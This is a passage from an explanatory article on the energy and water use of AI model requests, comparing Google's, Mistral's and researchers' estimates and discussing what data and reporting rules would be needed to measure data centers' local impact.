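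The figures are close, but they describe short exchanges with 2025 models. Jegham and colleagues estimated that a long request to some reasoning models uses more than 33 watt-hours, over 100 times Google's median of 0.24. An agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, and 500 calls at Google's median would use 120 watt-hours.

Estimates of water use differ much more. Google reported that its median request uses 0.26 milliliters for cooling its data centers. Shaolei Ren, who studies computing's water use at the University of California, Riverside, objected that Google had left out the water used by the power plants that supply its electricity. If those plants used 3 liters per kilowatt-hour, they would add about 0.7 milliliters and nearly quadruple the total. In July 2025, the French developer Mistral reported 45 milliliters for a page-long answer, about 170 times Google's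 figure. Mistral's number came from a life-cycle study that counted water use more broadly, so most of the difference may not reflect the efficiency of the models.

Total energy use can rise even when each request uses little energy. Google said the energy used by its median Gemini request fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, but its data centers' total electricity use rose by 27 percent in 2024. For a town deciding whether to allow a data center, total local use matters more than use per request. To find the effect on household bills, researchers would have to compare towns that got a data center with similar towns that didn't.

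The missing dataset would show how much electricity and water each data center uses for training, answering requests and other computing, and how many requests of each kind it handles. Developers and cloud companies hold these records, and utilities have the totals. The European Union requires larger data centers to report their energy and water use each year, but those reports don't separate AI from other work. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption for regulators, who don't have to publish it.

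In the United States, the Energy Information Administration, which collects official energy statistics, could require similar reports. Companies would have to meter or estimate how much of a shared building's energy AI uses, and they would object that the figures reveal their computing capacity to competitors. The agency could publish regional totals and keep each company's figures confidential. But in a region with only one large data center, the total would reveal its operator's use.
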